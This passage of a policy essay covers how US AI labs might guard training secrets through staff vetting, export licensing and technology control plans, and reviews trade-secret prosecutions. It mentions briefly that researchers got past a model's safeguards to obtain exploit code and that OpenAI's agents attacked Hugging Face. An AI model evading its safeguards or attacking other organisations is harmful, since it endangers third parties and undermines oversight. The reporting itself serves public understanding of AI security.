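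Strict monitoring of contacts with outsiders would flag researchers whose job is to talk to them. It would also give the company more power over those researchers, who might criticise it. Even Aschenbrenner lost his job at OpenAI in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what he was supposed to have leaked.

Another argument for diffusion is economic. If a cheaper training method spreads to ten companies, they can compete on price and their customers benefit, even though the inventor loses its lead. The strength of this argument depends on the technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast methods that improve medical reasoning with methods that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, and add that the balance of benefits and risks may shift as AI systems become more capable. General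 efficiency gains are the hardest cases because the methods that would benefit the most companies are also among the most useful to a hostile state.

### The argument that speed wins

Some people inside the companies would like stronger security but doubt that their leaders will accept the delay. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that speed mattered more to them than security, even against the country's greatest adversaries. He was describing their priorities and did not argue that secrets should spread.

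Five people familiar with OpenAI similarly told Reuters that staff had been warning about lax controls since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Frenkel and colleagues describe emails in which two employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The exchange involved the same choice between caution and speed, though it was about testing models rather than vetting staff.

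OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. This suggests that labs sometimes put security ahead of speed, at least after a public failure.

Brundage explains why a company might resist strict security measures even if it takes espionage seriously. A company with a lead of only a few months could not accept a measure that halved the pace of its research or drove its researchers to a nearby competitor. He thinks most security measures are much less disruptive than that. But AI research depends on conversation and wide access, and he warns that the most extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were meant to protect.

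This is a strong reason to expect that companies won't adopt government-standard vetting on their own, but a weaker reason against a common rule for all American companies. Aschenbrenner argues that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than waiting for a sudden government crackdown. Still, a domestic rule can't slow foreign competitors, and researchers who dislike it may leave the country.

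### What a short delay is worth

Advocates of vetting do not need a secret to last forever. Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. The gain in efficiency measured up to 2023 was 2.8-fold a year. At these two rates, a three-month lead in all methods is equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing power. On a $1 billion training run, that would save roughly $230 million to $290 million.

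That saving goes to the company. Aschenbrenner sees a public benefit in a longer lead over China. He argues that the United States could spend an extra six months making very powerful systems safe if it led by one or two years, but would have no time for this if it led by one or two months. This benefit depends on companies spending the time they gain on safety, and if DePue is right about their leaders, they may use it to move faster.

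Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could probably serve in a reactor as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons, and another physicist, Leo Szilard, persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then concluded from a faulty measurement that graphite would not work, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner, relying on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, thinks this wrong turn doomed the project. If so, withholding one result made a great difference. But the physicists kept it secret by agreeing not to publish, not by vetting each other, and Soviet spies later got into the American bomb project despite its security measures.

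### Rivals, hostile states and working pipelines

The sceptics' point about job moves is much weaker if the aim is only to keep secrets from hostile states. A vetting scheme could achieve that while letting researchers move freely between San Francisco companies.

Each new company that learns a secret is another place it can be stolen from, so the secret may be only as safe as its least secure holder. Foreign companies also recruit openly. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on a Google paper about its Gemini models, offering them senior posts under its technology chief in America. This account is second-hand, but it shows how a researcher could take her knowledge to a Chinese company without stealing a file or leaving the United States.

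Another reply is that building a working training pipeline takes more than an idea small enough to remember. Amodei's few lines of code still need chips, data and engineers, and Brundage adds that governments can control computing hardware more easily than ideas. This reply works well against the worry that researchers will gossip at parties, but less well against the worry that another lab will hire them, because that lab would also gain their experience.

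Brundage accepts that some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting for a time, but he doubts that a large national effort to protect most of them would be worthwhile. Vetting a few dozen people who know one important method would fit his view, but vetting thousands would not.

### Five questions on which the sides part

1. **Which route carries the most damaging leaks?** Vetting addresses the main problem if hostile states rely on insiders who knowingly help them. It addresses a small part if they rely mostly on hacking, elicitation, hiring or their own research.
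2. **Does vetting detect the people who matter?** Advocates expect deeper checks and continuous monitoring to find people whom a state has recruited or could coerce. Sceptics expect the dangerous person to look much like her colleagues until she acts.
3. **Can duties follow a person out of the door?** Vetting protects more if enforceable promises of silence last as long as the secret does.
4. **Would fewer holders do more?** Cutting a group from 800 people to 40 may reduce the risk more than examining all 800. It may also prevent the conversations that produce new ideas.
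5. **What does vetting cost?** Besides delay and lost researchers, the bill includes safety concerns that staff no longer feel free to raise. Advocates think the lead is worth that price, while sceptics fear that paying it would destroy the lead.

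## Licensing and graded screening of foreign nationals

American export law treats telling a foreign colleague about certain technology as an export, and the government can examine that colleague before allowing it. This suggests a middle course between vetting everyone and vetting nobody, in which a company would check people according to the technology they are about to receive and ask the government about hard cases. Some American officials have considered a simpler rule that would deny foreign employees access to frontier models.

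### How the deemed-export rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose licences mostly concern technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. "Technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so it includes know-how. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run but people cannot easily read.

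A company works out whether a conversation needs a licence in steps.

1. It checks the listener's status. Citizens, permanent residents (green card holders) and protected individuals such as refugees do not need a licence. Nearly everyone else in the country might, including researchers on work visas.
2. It asks whether a release will occur. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, that happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns of it in a spoken or written exchange. A glance at a whiteboard or an explanation over lunch can be enough.
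3. It rules out public information. The regulations do not apply to published technology or to fundamental research that its authors intend to publish.
4. It looks for the technology on the Commerce Control List. Technology that is subject to the regulations but missing from the list has the label EAR99, and foreign employees can usually receive it without a licence.
5. It checks the listener's country. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology there and no exception applies.

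BIS classifies foreign nationals by the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. In an example from BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an Indian citizen who has become a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even while working in the United States. By the same rule, a researcher who grew up in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if her parents still live in Beijing. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the agency looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties if someone's status is unclear.

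The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) set stricter rules for military technology. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, releasing such technology to a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship.

Algorithmic secrets do not qualify for the exclusions for public information. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines published technology as information that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the regulations, but the company can reverse this by publishing it. A developer could therefore publish a training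 recipe without a licence, but might need one to explain the same recipe to a Chinese employee while keeping it secret.

### How BIS judges an application

The rule regulates what technology a company shares with people, not whom it hires. BIS explains in its FAQ that a company may employ an Indian engineer who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List, its list of restricted parties. The company needs a licence only to share listed technology that would need a licence for export to India. If the engineer is on sabbatical and still employed by the restricted organisation, the company needs a licence to share any technology subject to the regulations, because sharing it with him amounts to sharing it with his employer. BIS justifies the system by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side.

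Each application covers one person, and BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) says the bureau will return without action any application that names several. The company submits the person's passport, visa and work authorisation, along with a letter that identifies the technology by its control-list number, explains exactly what the person will do with it, and states whether comparable technology is available abroad.

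A résumé lists the person's place of birth, every citizenship, education, past jobs and the skills learned in them, research, publications, and military service, including rank. The company must explain any gaps. It also sends its technology control plan, the written procedures for keeping the technology from people not permitted to receive it.

BIS approves an application if it sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised uses or users, and if the company accepts the conditions. The employee must promise in writing to get any authorisation the regulations require before passing the technology on. Once a year the company reports whether the employee's job or immigration status has changed. The licence applies only while the employee has a valid visa and permission to work.

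The process lets the government review a private employee who does no classified work, which is more than most AI companies can get through the clearance system. But the review is shallow, because the guidelines do not cover debts or require interviews with friends or former colleagues. A reviewer might notice that an applicant spent four years at a military research institute, but would have little chance of noticing that someone had begun paying her last spring. The yearly report does not cover new foreign contacts or unusual conduct.

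### Whether a training recipe needs a licence today

A lab probably doesn't need an export license to share a secret training recipe with a foreign national. The U.S. control list appears to have no entry for the know-how of training general-purpose AI models, so the recipe would normally be EAR99, the default class for unlisted items.

The government came closest in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have controlled exports of the unreleased weights of certain AI models, but not the know-how behind them. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025). A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still described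 a policy of non-enforcement.

Some work at an AI company may already require a licence for a foreign national. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and national security journal Just Security, argues that a model's answers can be controlled technology, for example when a researcher tests whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A foreign researcher might therefore need a licence to run that test but not to learn how her colleagues trained the model.

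BIS could add training methods to the list. It has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items it has not finished classifying, and Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models with dangerous capabilities. An entry for training methods would be harder to write because the list is public. A description precise enough to identify one valuable technique would give competitors a hint, but a vague one, such as "methods that make training more efficient", would cover the daily work of nearly every researcher at a frontier company.

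The Commerce Department can also act without changing the list, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The company then needs a licence for the particular transactions specified in the letter.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

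Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company that it needed an individually validated licence before it could supply either model to any destination in the world or to any foreign person, and threatened penalties for non-compliance. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the order, which applied "until further notice".

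Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the order covered its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the report, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

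The letter cited a danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, a power that an export-control expert said the department had never used. He also relied on a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

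Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Its lawyers point out that BIS treated remote use of software as outside export controls in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the approved list included more than 100 American institutions. The second letter did not mention Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export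 restrictions* reports that on 30 June the department withdrew all controls from both models, including those on deemed exports. Anthropic's foreign employees had been subject to the licence requirement for two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and more joint research. None of these remedies involved checking employees. The government restored the foreign staff's access without announcing any review of who they were, which suggests that it had not been worried about them in particular.

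In his second letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On the day he sent the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. Mayer Brown describes a developer's release on that date as a response to a government request, so officials can also influence access by negotiation. Just Security warns that any company could still receive a letter like Anthropic's about a future model.

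### What a letter about training methods could do

The June letter concerned the use of finished models, and the most serious legal doubt about it is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A similar letter about training methods would avoid that doubt, because a researcher who explains a secret method to a foreign colleague is passing on information directly. The department would still need grounds for the control, such as a danger that the method would reach a foreign intelligence service.

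Complying would be much harder, though. Anthropic could switch off two models within hours. A company could close a code repository to its foreign employees just as fast, but the employees would still remember the recipes they had been using.

Some of these researchers would have invented the recipes themselves. The rule covers releases to a foreign person, so as worded it would not restrict a researcher's knowledge of a technique she worked out herself. But her colleagues might need a licence to show her the results of the next experiment on it.

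RAND's scenario of a recipe pasted into a chat channel shows how quickly the paperwork would grow. If 40 people read the channel and 20 of them are foreign persons who need licences, the company must file 20 applications, and those 20 people cannot receive the recipe while BIS reviews the applications. Such a rule would protect new discoveries by keeping them from people who do not yet know them, but applying it to existing secrets would mostly interrupt the work of people who already do.

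### Graded screening

Just Security's article proposes the less drastic step of having AI companies adopt the technology control plans that defence contractors, chip makers and aerospace companies have used for decades. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-evaluation.

The article argues that screening should examine a person's contacts and conduct more than their nationality. Its model is a section of the ITAR under which nationality alone does not prevent someone from receiving military technical data. For certain transfers, an organisation may check employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or citizens, and business or financial ties. How closely the company screens someone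 would depend on what that person could do with their access.

| Access | Proposed screening |
|---|---|
| Most employees | Immigration status and the government's lists of restricted parties |
| People who query unreleased models or run cyber or weapons evaluations | A deeper review of substantive contacts |
| The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and the factors that adjudicators use for clearances, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability |

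The company would also log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

This proposal is cheaper than clearing everyone and fairer than excluding people by country. It would also fit a government programme to help companies with vetting, such as the one the White House outlined in June 2026. But it needs changes to protect training recipes. The article mentions source code as sensitive but bases its upper screening levels on access to models, weights and safeguards, so a researcher who knows the company's best training method could fall into the lowest level. The same could happen under the SL5 draft. Prompt logs also cannot record what researchers tell each other in person.

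A review of contacts could also revert to a test of nationality. Almost every researcher from China keeps in touch with relatives who are Chinese citizens. If phone calls to parents count against them, the review will flag nearly all Chinese staff and do little to distinguish between them. The review would be more useful if it concentrated on rarer signs, such as an undisclosed second job, payments from a foreign company or dealings with a government agency. Even then, it could miss the kind of coercion through relatives that the Harrises describe.

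Just Security supports its case with the long use of such plans in other industries, which shows that companies can hire foreign engineers and still operate under export law. The article gives no figures for how many diversions the plans have prevented. The comparison with AI labs is also limited, because much of a chip maker's controlled technology is in drawings and machines that it can lock away.

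Some researchers would still need licences if their work involved listed technology. Exceptions allow companies to share some of it with citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception exists for Chinese citizens, and under the ITAR the government's policy is to deny licences for them. Just Security proposes keeping Chinese staff out of work designed to draw weapons-related information from a model, such as certain biological evaluations, and letting them use the models otherwise. This would exclude few people, and only from a small amount of work. It would not protect training secrets, such as a recipe for a cheaper training run, because they are not weapon designs.

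### California's consumer-report law

Most frontier companies have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to background reports that an employer buys from an outside firm. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report.

Having to share the report with the job candidate is a modest burden in an ordinary check of past employment, but a bigger problem when the outside firm is looking for ties to a foreign intelligence service, since the report would show a spy what the investigators had found. Just Security cites testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. Lyons said that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because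 nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with a candidate.

To avoid this problem, the article suggests that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

Either would remove a protection against mistakes in background reports. A person who reads hers can point out that the debt or the company in Shanghai belongs to someone with the same name. A researcher who loses her access because of a secret recommendation cannot do that. A workable scheme would at least let an independent official hear her side and see the government's file. ICRAA is also a narrower obstacle than Lyons's testimony may suggest. Its duties, as the article describes them, apply to reports from third parties, so they do not prevent a company from watching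 its own repositories or asking employees to declare foreign work, although other privacy laws may limit this.

### Calls to bar foreign nationals

Before the June letter, Trump administration officials floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. According to Just Security, The Information, a technology news site, reported that industry pressure kept the idea out of the president's June executive order on AI.

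Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, has since campaigned publicly about foreign nationals at AI companies. "This is a national security threat," she told Fox News Digital, in remarks that Mint reported in October 2026. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information." She argued that a spy could do enough damage by learning what a company is working on and who its partners are. Kremer called for more federal oversight but, in the reported remarks, not for an outright ban.

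The best argument for barring foreign citizens from access to algorithmic secrets is that a ban does not depend on detecting who has been recruited. If vetting misses four recruited employees in five, a ban would still exclude any foreign citizens among those missed. It would also protect foreign citizens from coercion, since an intelligence service gains nothing by threatening the family of someone who has no secrets. RAND's highest security level comes close to such a ban.

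A ban on foreign nationals would deprive American labs of many leading researchers, since roughly 70 per cent of those in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them have become citizens or permanent residents, so the number affected would depend on how officials wrote the rule. A ban would also push out people who already hold secrets, and China, which recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, could hire some of them.

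The earlier invented figures illustrate how a ban on foreign researchers could make a leak more likely. At a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak each year, a foreign researcher who stays for the two years in which a secret is valuable adds a risk of about 1 per cent. If a ban makes her leave, and there is a 5 per cent chance that her next employer is tied to a hostile state, that secret is about five times as likely to be lost, though the ban does keep her from learning later ones. A ban is therefore easier to defend for new staff on a few highly sensitive projects than for people who have been doing the work for years.

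### Who falls outside the deemed-export rule

Kremer's remarks appeared after prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room. According to Mint, the engineer was a Saudi citizen and a US permanent resident, so his employer would not have needed a deemed-export licence to tell him anything. A licensing rule based on immigration status lets through many people whom a spy recruiter might target.

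| Person | Treatment under the deemed-export rule |
|---|---|
| American citizen with large debts | No licence needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | No licence needed |
| Chinese citizen who has won asylum in the United States | No licence needed |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Licence needed if the technology is listed and controlled for China |
| Canadian citizen on a work visa who used to be Chinese | Treated as Canadian |
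| Licensed employee who then gets a green card | The licence is no longer needed and the yearly reports end |

A researcher whom BIS considered risky enough to need a licence can receive the same technology without one after getting a green card, even though their relatives, debts and knowledge haven't changed. This is reasonable for controlling what reaches other countries, because permanent residents have usually committed themselves to living in the United States. But it is a crude way to find people who might betray a company. Graded screening would do this better if companies applied it to all staff with the same access, whatever their nationality.

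Another weakness is that the rule controls the moment when a foreign person receives technology, and the government focuses mostly on that moment rather than on what happens later. An older version of the regulations, described in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012), also counted it as a release when someone applied abroad the personal knowledge or technical experience they had acquired in the United States. BIS rewrote its definitions in 2016 in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and the current definition of a release lists only inspection and exchanges.

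A researcher who goes home and uses what she remembers without sharing it is therefore not obviously releasing anything. But she could hardly build a training pipeline without explaining it to her new team, and each explanation would be an exchange. If the technology were listed, she could need a licence to share it, and so could an American citizen who took the same job. Neither would need a licence to share an unlisted training recipe unless another restriction applied, such as one on the company receiving it.

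Reporting also ends when a licensed employee resigns. The company tells BIS that she has left, giving the reason and her new employer if it knows them, and BIS then stops asking for reports. Her written promise not to pass on the technology without permission may still bind her, but nobody regularly checks whether she is keeping it. If she moves from San Francisco to a laboratory in Shenzhen, the American government may learn where she has gone, but it would need other means to find out what she says there.

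## What the criminal cases show about employees who took secrets

Much of the public evidence on deliberate theft comes from a few court cases. Investigators can seize devices and read private messages, so court papers show in detail what an employee took and how the employer found out. In two recent cases from AI companies, a jury convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026, and a former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to bugging a conference room. Even with cases about self-driving cars and chips included, the sample is far too small to measure how common such theft is.

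### What prosecutors must prove

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal offences, one of which is trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832). Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret without permission, intended to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. Information counts as a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

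To prove economic espionage under 18 U.S.C. 1831, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. They do not have to show harm to the owner. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count, compared with 10 years and $250,000 for trade secret theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

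A theft can count as espionage even if no foreign government asked for the secret. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, argued that the espionage charges against him should be dismissed because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria said the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported.

Both offences can cover a secret that an employee remembers, because they include communicating or conveying a secret as well as copying it. An employee who recites a training recipe to a competitor could therefore be guilty. But prosecutors would have to prove what she said, and that it was a secret rather than part of her general skill. A log of downloaded files makes it much easier to prove what someone took. To prove what she said, prosecutors would probably need a recording or testimony from someone who heard her, and that person may be the one who wanted the secret.

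A defendant can also argue that the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep its information secret. Ding's lawyers told the jury that many Google employees and contractors could see much of what he took, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him anyway, so wide access inside a company doesn't necessarily defeat a prosecution.

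### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree. He joined Google in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. His job developing software for the data centres where Google trains large AI models gave him access to confidential information about their hardware and software.

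According to prosecutors in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024), he began copying confidential material into a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer. He went to China that October, stayed for nearly five months and met investors to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own Chinese AI company, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about either company.

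His method of copying was simple. He pasted text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. According to the indictment, this got past the software that Google used to stop confidential data from leaving. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment raised the number to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

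Google noticed some of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that an alert led an internal investigator to question him. Ding allegedly said he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned by email. Google learned only afterwards that he had presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in China, and that a colleague had been scanning his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

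The stolen pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026). Knowledge of this infrastructure helps a company train models cheaply, but it is not a recipe for the training itself. It also fills thousands of pages, more than anyone could memorize. The case is therefore better evidence about bulky engineering secrets than about an idea that fits into a few sentences.

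### Why the espionage convictions failed

The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of each offence after an 11-day trial. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reported that an FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. That conviction stood for less than seven months.

The government's evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state included his late 2023 application to a state "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes through which China recruits experts from abroad. In it, he wrote that he would help China have computing infrastructure on par with the international level. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government develop a supercomputer and AI chips.

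Judge Chhabria thought it was a "real stretch" for a reasonable jury to have convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, of espionage, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. In June 2026 he refused Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but left open the question of intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he threw out the seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand.

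The judge's reason was largely about timing. He wrote that the evidence did not prove what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when Ding was copying the files. Ding applied to the talent plan months later. If an engineer copies files to advance his own career and only later looks for government money, the copying is theft but not economic espionage.

The ruling is less reassuring than it sounds for someone trying to keep secrets from a hostile state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. That is true in law, but the Chinese government can obtain files held by a start-up in China much more easily than files on Google's servers. A security officer also doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt to close someone's account, and an undisclosed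 job as chief executive of a Chinese AI company would be reason enough.

In October 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). It did not have to convince a jury to do so. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

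On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They argued that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company, that he might be deported, and that the publicity was enough to deter others. The range under the sentencing guidelines was zero to six months. The judge exceeded it, partly to deter others, and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

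In August he had called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a disorganised amateur could copy from Google for almost a year without anyone stopping him, a trained agent could presumably have done better.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the recorder at OpenAI

The allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan involve speech rather than documents. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The recorder was built around a microcontroller that costs $24 on Amazon.

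Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and spent five years at Meta. He became a permanent resident in 2020 and joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors say he was not authorized to enter the room. After finding the device, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. Staff found a second, similar device the same day in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Investigators also linked him to chatbot queries, made through his wife's account, about building and hiding a recorder. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

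OpenAI found no files on the first device's memory card. Prosecutors later told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's own computer, including dozens recorded at OpenAI throughout September. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reports that some had AI-generated transcripts, and that he had apparently sorted them by date and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. It also reports that his phone held a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership. If this is right, he had been recording for weeks before anyone noticed.

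Whether he did it for anyone else is disputed. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). NDTV reported that this person had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors also said a Saudi official had paid for a one-way ticket for the engineer's family, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Office Allegedly Had Saudi Backing*. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had booked the trip before the investigation became public.

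The charge is much narrower than these claims. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes that the indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and not of trade secret theft or economic espionage. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A few days later one of them told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Possessing such material does not alone prove theft, which also requires the intent described in the statute.

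Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but released him in late November on a $1 million bond. Tse said that the case did not, for now, involve a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, though the defence wants to delay it.

Even if every allegation is true, the recordings may contain little about training methods. OpenAI says it has seen no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights or source code, and prosecutors describe the meetings as covering partnerships and capabilities, among other subjects. But recording would work just as well in a meeting about a training recipe. It turns what the participants know into files, even if none of them is disloyal. A company that vetted only the people invited to its most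 sensitive meetings would not have vetted Alfozan.

### Cars, chips and one civil suit

Employees have taken secrets from technology companies for years. Apple lost material from its secret self-driving car project in three cases. In 2018, Xiaolang Zhang returned from paternity leave, during which he had visited China, and told Apple he was leaving to work for the Chinese car company XMotors. His manager became suspicious, and Apple's security staff found that he had been downloading far more than usual. Agents arrested him at San Jose airport on his way to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days.

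Jizhong Chen came to Apple's attention in January 2019 because a colleague saw him taking photographs in the project's restricted workspace, according to the complaint against him. After Weibao Wang left, Apple reviewed its logs in 2018 and found that he had accessed large amounts of project material in his last days there. Prosecutors say he had accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company more than four months before he told Apple he was leaving. He flew to China on the night agents searched his home, so the charges prosecutors announced in 2023 have not come to trial.

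Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer on the Google self-driving car project that became Waymo, took his files to an American rival. Waymo said he downloaded more than 14,000 files shortly before he left in January 2016 to start a company, which Uber bought that summer. Late that year, a supplier mistakenly copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own.

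Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, a weekly record of the project's progress that included technical problems the team had faced and overcome. Experienced AI researchers are so valuable because they have similar knowledge of what failed. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

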